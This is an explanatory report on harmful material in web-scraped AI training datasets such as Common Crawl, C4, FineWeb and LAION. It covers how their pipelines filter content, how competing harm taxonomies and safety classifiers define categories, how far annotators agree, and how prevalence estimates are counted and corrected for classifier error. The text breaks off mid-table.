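# Harmful content in AI training datasets: categories, prevalence and filtering

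## What is web training data, and how does harmful material get into it?

Web training data is the text and captioned images that developers copy from public web pages to train AI models. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. An image generator learns from captioned images. Both need far more examples than people could write or check by hand, so developers turn to the open web.

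The web also holds pornography, racist abuse, guides to self-harm and images that are illegal to own, and some of this ends up in training datasets. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) estimates that 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages in large web text collections are toxic, meaning that the page itself promotes or expresses a harm. Another 3.4 to 10.6% only discuss a harm, as a news report or medical leaflet does. C4, a popular collection of web text, has 365 million documents, so even 2.1% would be more than seven million.

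### One page's route into a training set

Web training data usually starts with Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away free. Its crawler is a program that fetches pages and collects the addresses of new ones. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how the crawler selects pages, since it can't fetch them all. Each web domain gets a score, its "harmonic centrality", which rises with the number of other domains that link to it, with indirect links counting for less. Domains with higher scores are more likely to be included in a crawl, and more of their pages are fetched. The score doesn't depend on what the pages contain.

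Suppose a web crawler collects a thread from a forum where people encourage each other to starve themselves. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents a modern text pipeline in enough detail to trace what would happen to that thread. The pipeline produced FineWeb, a text dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Common Crawl stores the thread as raw HTML, including menus and cookie notices. A text-extraction program first removes this clutter and keeps the main text. In the crawl described in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the plain-text files take up about 7% of the space of the raw ones. Next, a small program guesses the page's language and scores its confidence in the guess. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues,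 2021) reports that C4 required 0.99. A thread in plain English should pass either test.

Quality filters are applied next, and they mostly check the form of the text. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. To choose such rules, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data with and without each of 16 candidate filters, and kept the three that most improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They did not measure harm in this process, so posts by people starving themselves can get through if they are written in full sentences, while a recipe may be removed for bad formatting.

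The pipeline removes duplicates by comparing five-word sequences between pages and keeping only one of any that are roughly 75% alike or more. It does this within each crawl separately, because removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once brought little improvement in the trained models. As a result, a thread that Common Crawl fetched ten times can stay in FineWeb ten times. According to Baack, about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one. The first round of filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates cut that to 20 trillion, and further quality filters brought it to 15 trillion.

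Pipelines filter for harm at different stages, and the filtering can be minimal. FineWeb's harm filter only checks web addresses, near the start of the pipeline, against a blocklist of adult and malicious sites. The starvation thread stays in the dataset if its forum isn't on that list. According to the dataset's description page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, its makers deliberately avoided toxicity classifiers because these tend to mark text about particular social groups as toxic. A significant number of toxic documents remain, according to the official *FineWeb Datasheet*. C4's makers used a blunter filter, removing every document that contained any word from a public list of "dirty" words. Dodge and colleagues hosted the dataset with and without this filter, which removed 30 million documents containing about a fifth of the tokens. Most words on the list concern sex, so the starvation thread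 would probably have passed this filter too.

The text that remains after filtering goes into pretraining, where a model typically sees each text once or a few times. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering, and *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reported toxic content in datasets whose makers had filtered by web address and bad words.

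### Images and their captions

Image datasets are collected indirectly because Common Crawl stores very few images. It keeps each page's HTML, which contains the images' addresses and often their alt-text, a caption that screen readers read aloud and search engines use for indexing. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes how the nonprofit LAION used these addresses and captions to build the largest public image-text dataset at the time.

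LAION extracted every image tag that had alt-text, detected the language of the caption, and downloaded the pictures from their original sites using about 300 small rented computers. It discarded captions under five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. The last and largest cut used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are more similar when the sentence fits the picture. LAION dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which reduced the collection from 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

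That test measures how well the caption fits the image, so a pornographic picture with an accurate caption passes as easily as a photograph of an armchair. LAION also used CLIP to remove material it judged to be illegal, and ran two more classifiers on the rest, one for sexual content and one for other inappropriate images. It tagged the images these classifiers flagged but kept them in the dataset, so that users could decide whether to exclude them. The dataset is a list of web addresses and captions with scores attached, including an NSFW ("not safe for work") score, which estimates how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only. Their paper lists Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, among the models already trained on it.

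### The datasets that recur

Most studies of harmful training data examine the same few collections, largely because these are public. One of them, Common Crawl, is the source of all the others. Common Crawl reported 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a paper on a more recent text dataset, gives the total over 18 years as more than 250 billion. C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) comes from a single crawl of April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced it as about 750 gigabytes of "reasonably clean and natural English text". FineWeb has grown since its release. LAION-5B includes both LAION-2B-en and the earlier LAION-400M.

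| Dataset | Date | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Since 2008, roughly monthly | 2.2 billion pages in November 2026 | Raw material for the datasets below |
| C4 | 2019 | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens | Google's T5 and Switch Transformer language models |
| FineWeb | 2024, extended in 2025 | 15 trillion tokens at release, now over 18.5 trillion | Open pretraining data for English language models |
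| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million image-text pairs | Open versions of CLIP; several image generators |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.32 billion English pairs | Stable Diffusion; open versions of CLIP |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs in over 100 languages | Source of smaller, more specialised sets |

Evidence from these datasets applies only loosely to the newest commercial models, because several leading companies run their own crawlers and many no longer disclose what they train on.

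### Why Common Crawl leaves harmful pages in

Common Crawl chooses not to remove the worst pages before releasing its data, for reasons that go back to its origins. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, worried that one company's store of web data would give it a monopoly on innovation. For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers. The director told Baack that any page the organisation removed might be valuable to somebody, such as a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a particular country. The director also objected in principle to keeping machines away from pages that people are allowed to read. In the director's view, anyone who wants to change how a language model behaves should filter "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

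Spam is the exception, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler and staff then free it by hand. Since 2025 the archive has also carried IBM's GneissWeb annotations, which are labels that let users select pages by quality and by subjects such as medicine or education.

This policy suits an archive, but Common Crawl is now used mainly by AI developers. Mozilla (2024) examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on Common Crawl data. Over 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from it. Baack argues that those left to filter the data often do it badly. They reuse a few ready-made versions, such as C4, whose creators built them to train a model and did not fix them after they were criticised. Baack would like separate organisations dedicated to filtering the archive and keeping the filters up to date.

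### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a program that gives an item a label or a score for some category, such as a number from 0 to 1 for "toxic". The threshold is the score above which an item counts as toxic, and a filter removes items that exceed it. Thresholds don't transfer from one classifier to another. For example, Mendu and colleagues settled on 0.4 for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, and 0.05 for HateBERT, a model for detecting hate speech.

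In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web pages, 40 are toxic, which is near the top of the range that Mendu and colleagues reported. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 50 pages, of which 32 are toxic and 18 are harmless. One of the harmless pages might be a charity's page on suicide prevention.

- Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic: 32 out of 50, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags: 32 out of 40, or 80%.
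- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags by mistake: 18 out of 960, or 1.9%.

If the threshold is lowered to 0.2, the classifier flags 120 pages, 38 of them toxic. Recall rises to 95%, but precision drops to 32% and the false-positive rate rises to 8.5%. Somebody has to decide whether catching six more toxic pages is worth losing 64 more harmless ones.

Precision also depends on how common the category is. If only 4 of the 1,000 pages were toxic, the same classifier at the 0.5 threshold, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch about three of them and flag about 19 harmless pages. Its precision would then be around 14%.

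HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues' classifier for whole web pages, reached 88% precision and 81% recall on toxic pages. But they had removed most of the safe pages to balance the data, so precision would probably be lower on an ordinary crawl. The test labels also came from a prompted OpenAI model, so the scores measure agreement with that model more than with people.

### Filtering, tuning and checking outputs

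Filtering determines what data a model learns from during pretraining. Developers can also address harm at two later stages. After pretraining, they can tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it refuses harmful requests, such as one for suicide methods. Once the model is in use, a second program such as Llama Guard can check requests and replies and block harmful ones without changing the model.

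These later steps partly explain why developers have tolerated weak filters. Baack argues that poor filtering shifts the burden onto tuning, that nobody knows whether tuning can contain the problem as models grow, and that the work often falls to human moderators in precarious jobs. Mendu and colleagues show Qwen2, a safety-tuned language model, answering a question about self-harm with usable methods. This single example shows that a tuned model can still produce harmful material, but not how often it does.

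### Four questions about each category

Researchers use several competing schemes to categorize harmful content. Under any of them, four separate questions apply to each category: how common it is in the data, how it affects a model trained on it, how severely it harms both the people who appear in the material and the people who encounter the model's output, and how well a classifier can detect it.

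The legality of harmful material, its prevalence and how easily it can be detected are largely separate questions. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, even if a dataset contains only one such image. Ease of detection also varies by category. In its test, the HarmFormer classifier caught 88% of the toxic pages on sex and on self-harm, but only 44% of the hateful or violent ones.

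## How are the categories of harmful content defined?

Each group that builds a filter writes or adapts its own list of harms, and the lists divide the same material differently. For example, Mendu and colleagues treat hate and violence as one category, so they report a single recall figure for HarmFormer on hateful and violent pages. Separate categories would have given two figures, which might have been far apart. Estimates of the prevalence of "hate" also depend on what the people counting decided to include.

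### Seven schemes

For most of the past decade, researchers measured harmful text with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that many publishers used to moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores narrower attributes, such as insult and threat. TensorFlow's *civil comments*, a public dataset of about two million comments, has almost the same labels. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the datasets that researchers labelled with it will still reflect its definition.

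*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw's popular definition of toxicity describes a comment that is both rude and likely to drive someone away, but its instructions to annotators require only one of the two. The paper also cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic posts don't reliably drive people away. Jigsaw defines each narrower attribute in one sentence and doesn't explain how the attributes relate to one another.

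Mendu and colleagues designed their scheme to label whole web pages. Each page gets a separate label for each of five harms: Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or carries it out. One page can therefore be Toxic for self-harm and Topical for illegal activities.

PleIAs, a Paris company that works with out-of-copyright text, needed a scheme for classifying harmful content in old books and newspapers. Its scheme, described in *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), covers four kinds of bias, plus violence, and scores each from 0 to 3. A text scores 0 if it mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, 1 if it only implies a bias, 2 if it states one clearly but without aggression, and 3 if it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Annotators ignored slurs in scoring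 so that the resulting classifier, Celadon, would respond to attitudes more than to vocabulary. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, the team found that "bitch" always meant a dog or another animal.

LAION's NSFW score for images covers only sexual explicitness, so a photograph of a lynching can score close to zero. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) considered such classifiers too rigid. *LlavaGuard*, their paper, defines nine categories, each with lists of what an image should not contain and what it can contain.

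Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are meant for chatbot conversations, though researchers also run them on web text. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 categories, 13 of them from a list by MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium. NVIDIA lists the same 14 for the newer Llama Guard 4. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has nine categories and adds a "controversial" label for material that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies.

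| Scheme | Written for | Categories | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Online comments | Toxicity; severe toxicity; insult; profanity; identity attack; threat; sexually explicit | A score from 0 to 1 for each |
| HarmFormer | Web pages | Hate and violence; ideological harm (such as misinformation); sexual content; illegal activities; self-inflicted harm | Safe, Topical or Toxic for each |
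| Celadon | Historical books and newspapers | Bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability; violence and abuse | 0 to 3 for each |
| LAION's NSFW score | Web images | Sexually explicit images | One score |
| LlavaGuard | Images | Hate, humiliation and harassment; violence, harm and cruelty; sexual content; nudity; criminal planning; weapons and substance abuse; self-harm; animal cruelty; disasters and emergencies | Safe or unsafe, plus a category |
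| Llama Guard 3 | Chatbot requests and replies | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; indiscriminate weapons; hate; suicide and self-harm; sexual content; elections; misuse of code-running tools | Safe or unsafe, plus categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Chatbot requests and replies | Violence; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content; personal information; suicide and self-harm; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics; copyright violation; jailbreaks (requests only) | Safe, controversial or unsafe, plus a category |

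### Where the boundaries fall

The schemes differ most in how they classify hate. HarmFormer puts it in the same category as violence, while LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 separate the two. Qwen3Guard has no hate category and places hate speech under "Unethical Acts", along with insults, defamation and extremism. Celadon divides hate by target, so it is the only one of these schemes that lets researchers count religious bias separately from racism.

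Perspective's main score measures toxicity, which is different from hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues stress that toxicity covers rudeness in general, while hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. Swearing at a referee is toxic but not hateful, whereas a calm essay arguing that one race is inferior is hateful even if it isn't especially rude. They found published studies of hate speech that measured toxicity instead, with no mention of the difference.

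The schemes also differ in how they treat sexual content. LlavaGuard separates it from nudity, because a picture can have either without the other. Helff and colleagues had people label the images used to train and test the classifier. The labelers marked an image of a couple in public, with one person's hand on the other's buttocks, as unsafe sexual content, and an image of shirtless people playing chess in a pool as safe. Llama Guard 3 has separate categories for erotica, sex crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. Celadon has no category for sexual content, only one for gender bias that includes sexual harassment, so pornography without any bias or violence would score 0 in every category.

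The forum thread on starvation shows that a harm can fall outside a scheme. HarmFormer's self-harm category covers pro-anorexia communities, and Llama Guard 3's lists disordered eating. But Perspective and Celadon would cover the thread only if its members also insulted or threatened each other.

Privacy and intellectual property have their own categories only in the two chatbot schemes. A toxicity filter would pass a leaked list of names and home addresses because it contains no rude words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three chatbot safety classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" labels concerned intellectual property or privacy. The categories Qwen3Guard flagged most often in the same sentences were non-violent illegal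 acts and politically sensitive topics. Some of these labels may be wrong. Meta, which developed Llama Guard 3, warns that judging intellectual property, defamation or election claims may require up-to-date knowledge of the facts.

### Mentioning a harm and promoting it

In Mendu and colleagues' scheme, a suicide-prevention page that describes warning signs and gives a helpline number is Topical, while a pro-suicide page that presents suicide as beautiful and compares methods is Toxic. The two pages may share most of their vocabulary. A news report that quotes a politician's racist speech is also Topical, provided the reporter neither justifies nor promotes the speech.

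Mendu and colleagues describe this as a distinction of intent, but a classifier has only the text as input. One of their examples of a Toxic page is a guide to vomiting quickly and quietly, from a website about soundproofing. Its author may not have meant to encourage eating disorders, but the instructions would work just as well for someone who has one. The boundary between Safe and Topical is also blurry. The table that sets out the scheme describes Safe text as "educational" but lists ethical hacking tutorials and relationship education under Topical.

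News reports are the hardest pages to classify. Mendu and colleagues tested the prompted OpenAI model that produced the labels for HarmFormer against pages labelled by experts. The model reached 89% precision and 87% recall on toxic sexual pages, but only 73% precision and 61% recall on toxic hate and violence. They attribute the lower scores to pages that report hateful statements or acts without endorsing them.

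Other schemes make the distinction in their wording, but only for some categories. Llama Guard 3 covers replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" crimes or self-harm, so a factual account of a murder is acceptable. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an early version of the list that Meta adapted, excludes facts about violent crimes. For sexual content, however, Llama Guard 3 covers any reply that contains erotica, whatever its purpose. Qwen3Guard's violence category includes depictions of violence as well as instructions, so a battle scene in a novel could count.

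LlavaGuard's rules allow prevention resources and respectful news coverage. They also allow material on how crimes happen, as long as it isn't detailed enough to serve as a guide. This limit matters because material written to condemn a crime can still include instructions for committing it.

### One news report under three schemes

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports an arson attack on a mosque. The article quotes two sentences from the suspect's online post, which calls Muslims vermin and urges others to burn more mosques. It then describes the caretaker's burns and ends with a police appeal for witnesses. The written definitions give a fair idea of how each scheme would label the article.

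Perspective scores short pieces of text with no information about who is speaking. To use it on web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score. The piece with the suspect's words would probably score high for toxicity, identity attack and threat. The whole article would get that score, so a filter would remove it as toxic.

In Mendu and colleagues' scheme, the article is Topical for hate and violence, and probably for illegal activities too, since arson is a crime. A filter that removes only Toxic pages should keep it. HarmFormer might still misclassify it, because most of the model's false positives were news reports like this one.

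The article scores 0 for religious bias on Celadon's scale because the reporter mentions the hatred objectively. Its violence score is less certain, because that category includes overly graphic descriptions, and the details of the burns might raise the score to 1 or more. Arnett and colleagues used a language model to label most of their training examples, and found that it was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. Under their policy, texts with low scores stay in the dataset with a content warning, and a language model rewrites the worst texts. The article would most likely stay, perhaps with a warning.

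### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that it misses less. People can promote a harm through hints and innuendo, which a definition that requires open endorsement lets through. Mendu and colleagues used a broad definition as a first pass when they built their test set. They told an OpenAI model to pick out any page with even a remote connection to one of the five harms. In a trial it caught all of about 200 known pages, and it then cut a million random pages to about 50,000. Experts labelled a sample of 491. A broad definition works well when somebody checks the results, but usually nobody checks the results of a filter on a pretraining dataset.

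Broad categories are also easier to train a classifier on, because each has more examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories for this reason. However, the broader labels are less detailed. One of the seven covers instructions for both violent acts and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell from the label which kind an example contains.

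A narrow definition of harmful content keeps pages that discuss harmful subjects in the dataset. By Mendu and colleagues' figures for C4, removing Topical pages as well as Toxic ones would discard roughly four times as many documents as removing Toxic pages alone, including medical advice, history and journalism. They argue that models need such pages to handle sensitive subjects well, though they had not yet trained a model to test this. A narrow definition also keeps any harmful words that those pages quote, and a language model learns to predict the quotations as well as the commentary around them.

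Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content that users can choose to count as either safe or unsafe. Its developers trained pairs of classifiers, one inclined to call things unsafe and the other inclined to call them safe, and marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed. On a test set called Aegis, the largest version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) of 91.4 when controversial items counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On another test set, ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 when they counted as unsafe and 82.8 when they counted as safe. The people who labelled the two test sets evidently used different thresholds for unsafe content, so a classifier can score well or badly on the same kind of material depending on whose definition the test uses.

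### How far people agree

Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. All of them correct for luck: 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In Stranisci and colleagues' study, two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences and agreed on 85% of them. Because both chose to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46. The kappa between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard was only 0.30 on the wider set of sentences.

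People agree more readily about sexual explicitness than about hate. The best comparison comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), in which annotators judged tweets in several languages. Their agreement on adult content averaged 0.71. Their agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral was "moderate", which usually means about 0.4 to 0.6. The comparison is imperfect because a three-way choice offers more ways to disagree than a yes or no. Other work on hate falls in the same range. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports 0.55 for entries modelled on real online hate, and cites 0.45 for an earlier dataset.

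The likely reason is that explicitness is visible. LlavaGuard's rule on nudity names the body parts that must not be shown, and two people will usually agree on whether a photograph shows them. Whether a statement is hateful depends on who is speaking, whom they are speaking about, and the history between them. For example, a slur that is an attack when a stranger says it can be a joke between friends who have reclaimed it.

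Annotators agree much less about sexual content when they have to grade it. People who can recognize pornography may still disagree about what counts as "mildly suggestive". *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016) had people rate text excerpts on four levels, from nothing inappropriate to explicit. Kappa was 0.13 for sexual content and 0.17 for violence. Kappa counts a one-step difference as complete disagreement, but even a measure that gives credit for near misses showed only weak agreement.

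Training and discussion help annotators agree. The two experts in Mendu and colleagues' study, each with more than five years of experience, reached an agreement score of 0.77 across all five harms and discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. The study gives no separate score for hate, so agreement on that category may be lower.

### Definitions across cultures

Some disagreements reflect different norms more than unclear wording. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme overlooks such norms and give the example of a page that recommends head massages, which could offend people in cultures where the head is sacred. The MLCommons list is meant to reflect international norms, but its authors wrote it for English and say that it needs testing in other languages.

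Definitions of hate speech differ even in whom they list as possible targets. Llama Guard 3's definition names caste, which matters a great deal in India, but LlavaGuard's does not. LlavaGuard's list of characteristics is open-ended, though, so a classifier might still include caste.

Helff and colleagues handle such differences by letting users edit the rules. For example, a user in a country where cannabis is legal can move a rule about it from the forbidden list to the permitted one. This suits a filter on a chatbot's output, which a company can adjust for each country. It helps less with pretraining data, because a developer normally filters the data once for a model that will be used worldwide.

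Annotators may apply a translated scheme less consistently in some languages than in others. In *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse in three languages, annotators decided whether each item was gendered. Agreement was 0.66 in French, 0.55 in Swahili and 0.40 in Arabic. Culture may not fully explain the gap, since the posts also differed between languages. Classifiers can be even more uneven. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive English word a toxicity score of 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi 0.10.

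## How is harmful content counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Even with an agreed definition of harmful content, two billion web pages are too many for people to check, so researchers estimate its prevalence. They search for listed words, run a trained classifier, prompt a large language model, or have people read a sample. Different methods can give very different estimates. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten datasets, found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents using a word list and in 5.75% using a classifier.

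### Word lists

For a word-list count, researchers collect terms typical of a category, and a program counts every page that contains enough of them. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 crawl. Their hate terms came from Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary, and their sexual terms came from adult websites.

| Listed terms on the page | Pages counted as hateful | Pages counted as sexual |
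|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 17.78% | 2.36% |
| At least 3 | 6.38% | 1.36% |
| At least 10 | 1.16% | 0.73% |

Hate looks more than seven times as common as sexual content if a page needs only one listed term to be counted, but only 1.6 times as common if it needs ten. Luccioni and Viviano chose a minimum of three for hate because they knew that word lists produce many false positives, but they had no labelled pages to show that three was right.

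A word list also finds very little in a dataset already filtered with a similar list. That explains the 0.01% figure for C4, whose makers had removed every document containing a "dirty" word. The highest word-list figure in *What's In My Big Data?* was 17%, for a collection of academic papers, where many matches probably had a clinical or scholarly meaning.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people label thousands of examples and a program learns which features go with each label. The classifier then scores new text, and researchers count the items that score above a threshold. A classifier can recognise hate speech that contains no slurs, but it may do worse on text unlike its training examples.

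Luccioni and Viviano ran two hate classifiers on their sample, both trained largely on social media posts. HateSonar flagged 4.02% of pages and DELIMIT flagged 5.24%, not far from the 6.38% that the three-term word list flagged. These similar totals are weak evidence that any of them is correct, because the methods flagged different pages. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

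The amount of text counted as harmful depends as much on the classifier's threshold as on the classifier itself. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens. Its developers trained two classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or other "not safe for work" text, and scored each sentence from Common Crawl separately. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004, meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, removed 29.1 to 34.9%. The team chose 0.4 because the stricter setting would have left too little text, so the amount removed reflects a decision about dataset size and is not a measure of toxicity.

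### Prompted language models

Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model written definitions and some examples, and have it label each page. The definitions are easy to change, and the model can take context into account. Labeling billions of pages this way is expensive, so teams often have a large model label a sample and then train a small model on those labels.

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label documents for 18 properties, including harmful content on a five-level scale. They wrote about 8,000 words of instructions and had several leading models label the training examples. Some of these models' content filters blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a few by hand. The largest of the small models then labelled three billion documents. The team checked its labels on 3,000 documents against those of Google's Gemini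 3 Pro, not against human labels. They acknowledge that the two models may share the same mistakes, which a high agreement score would not reveal.

A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues wrote their prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which caught 79% of the toxic pages in their test. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash caught 55%, Gemma 2 caught 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. The comparison favors GPT-4o because nobody had adapted the prompt to the other models, but it shows that a count depends on the combination of prompt and model.

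### Reading a sample

The most direct method is to label a random sample of pages by hand and report the share that is harmful. Annotators disagree, especially about hate, but the count doesn't depend on a classifier.

Harmful content is hard to measure from a random sample because it is rare. If 0.2% of pages are hateful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two, and finding two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.7%. Researchers therefore tend to count harmful pages with a classifier and use human labels to test it. A useful test needs many harmful pages, so they search for such pages and add them to the test set.

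### Documents, sentences and tokens

*What's In My Big Data?* applied its classifier to each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. Long documents therefore had more chances to be counted. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of harmless documents with 50 sentences and 39% of those with 500.

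The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. An offensive word appeared in 13.8% of documents in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 0.89% of captions in LAION-2B-en. But captions are short, and as a share of all tokens, the main group of offensive words was nearly twice as common in LAION-2B-en (0.086%) as in OpenWebText (0.046%).

Models learn from tokens, so a document count can miss material that affects them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI trained it on English documents, but it learned some French from short quotations in them. A count of French documents would have missed those quotations. Rathi and Radford also trained models on data without medical content, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced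 medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and harmed the models' understanding of biology less.

In image-text datasets, researchers can count either harmful pictures or harmful captions. The Hate Content Rate used on LAION measures captions, so it misses a hateful picture with a bland description.

### How Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt

The most detailed counts for web text come from Mendu and colleagues' Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). They tested it on the 491 pages that their two experts had labelled. They drew most of these from the roughly 50,000 pages that had passed the broad first screening, spreading the sample across the topics within each harm, and added some unrelated pages for variety.

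| Harm | Toxic pages in the test set | TTP's precision | TTP's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

In detecting toxic pages of any kind, TTP reached 0.87 precision and 0.79 recall, while Perspective API reached 0.80 and 0.51 on the same pages. Perspective API's flags were nearly as likely to be correct, but it missed about half of the toxic pages, partly because its training focused on hate, sexual content and bias.

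These scores may overstate how well TTP performs. Mendu and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly to improve its results on this collection of pages, though they mention holding some back for development. Apart from the unrelated pages, the experts also saw only pages that had got through the first screening. If the screening prompt missed some kind of toxic page, the scores would barely reflect the omission. The test also included only 12 toxic pages on self-harm, so a single page changes recall for that category by about eight percentage points.

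### Correcting a count for errors

A raw count mixes harmful pages that the classifier caught with harmless pages that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It was originally used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, the classifier flagged 5%, with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.875%. The formula gives (5 − 1.875) ÷ (80 − 1.875) = 4%, which is the true figure.

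Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction when language models grade other models' answers. They also show which way a raw count errs. It is too high whenever the true rate is below

false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + share of harmful pages missed).

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and misses 13% of harmful ones will overcount any category that makes up less than about 7% of the data. Every category in Mendu and colleagues' study appears to be well below that.

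Mendu and colleagues report TTP's counts without correcting them for its errors. Their published figures allow a rough correction, which is not in their paper and assumes that the precision and recall scores apply to all 491 pages. For sexual content, a recall of 0.87 on 41 toxic pages means that TTP caught about 36, and a precision of 0.89 means that it flagged about 40 in total. About four of the 450 pages without toxic sexual content were therefore flagged wrongly, a false-positive rate of about 1%. TTP flagged 2.2% of Common Crawl pages for toxic sexual content, so the corrected rate is (2.2 − 1.0) ÷ (87 − 1.0), or about 1.4%.

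For hate and violence, TTP caught about 26 of 43 toxic pages, a detection rate near 61%, and wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 448, a false-positive rate near 2.2%. But it flagged only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages for this harm. Correcting that figure for both error rates gives (0.2 − 2.2) ÷ (61 − 2.2), or −3.4%, which is impossible. The same calculation fails for three more categories.

| Harm | Estimated false-positive rate | Observed in Common Crawl | "Corrected" rate |
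|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 1.0% | 0.8% | −0.3% |
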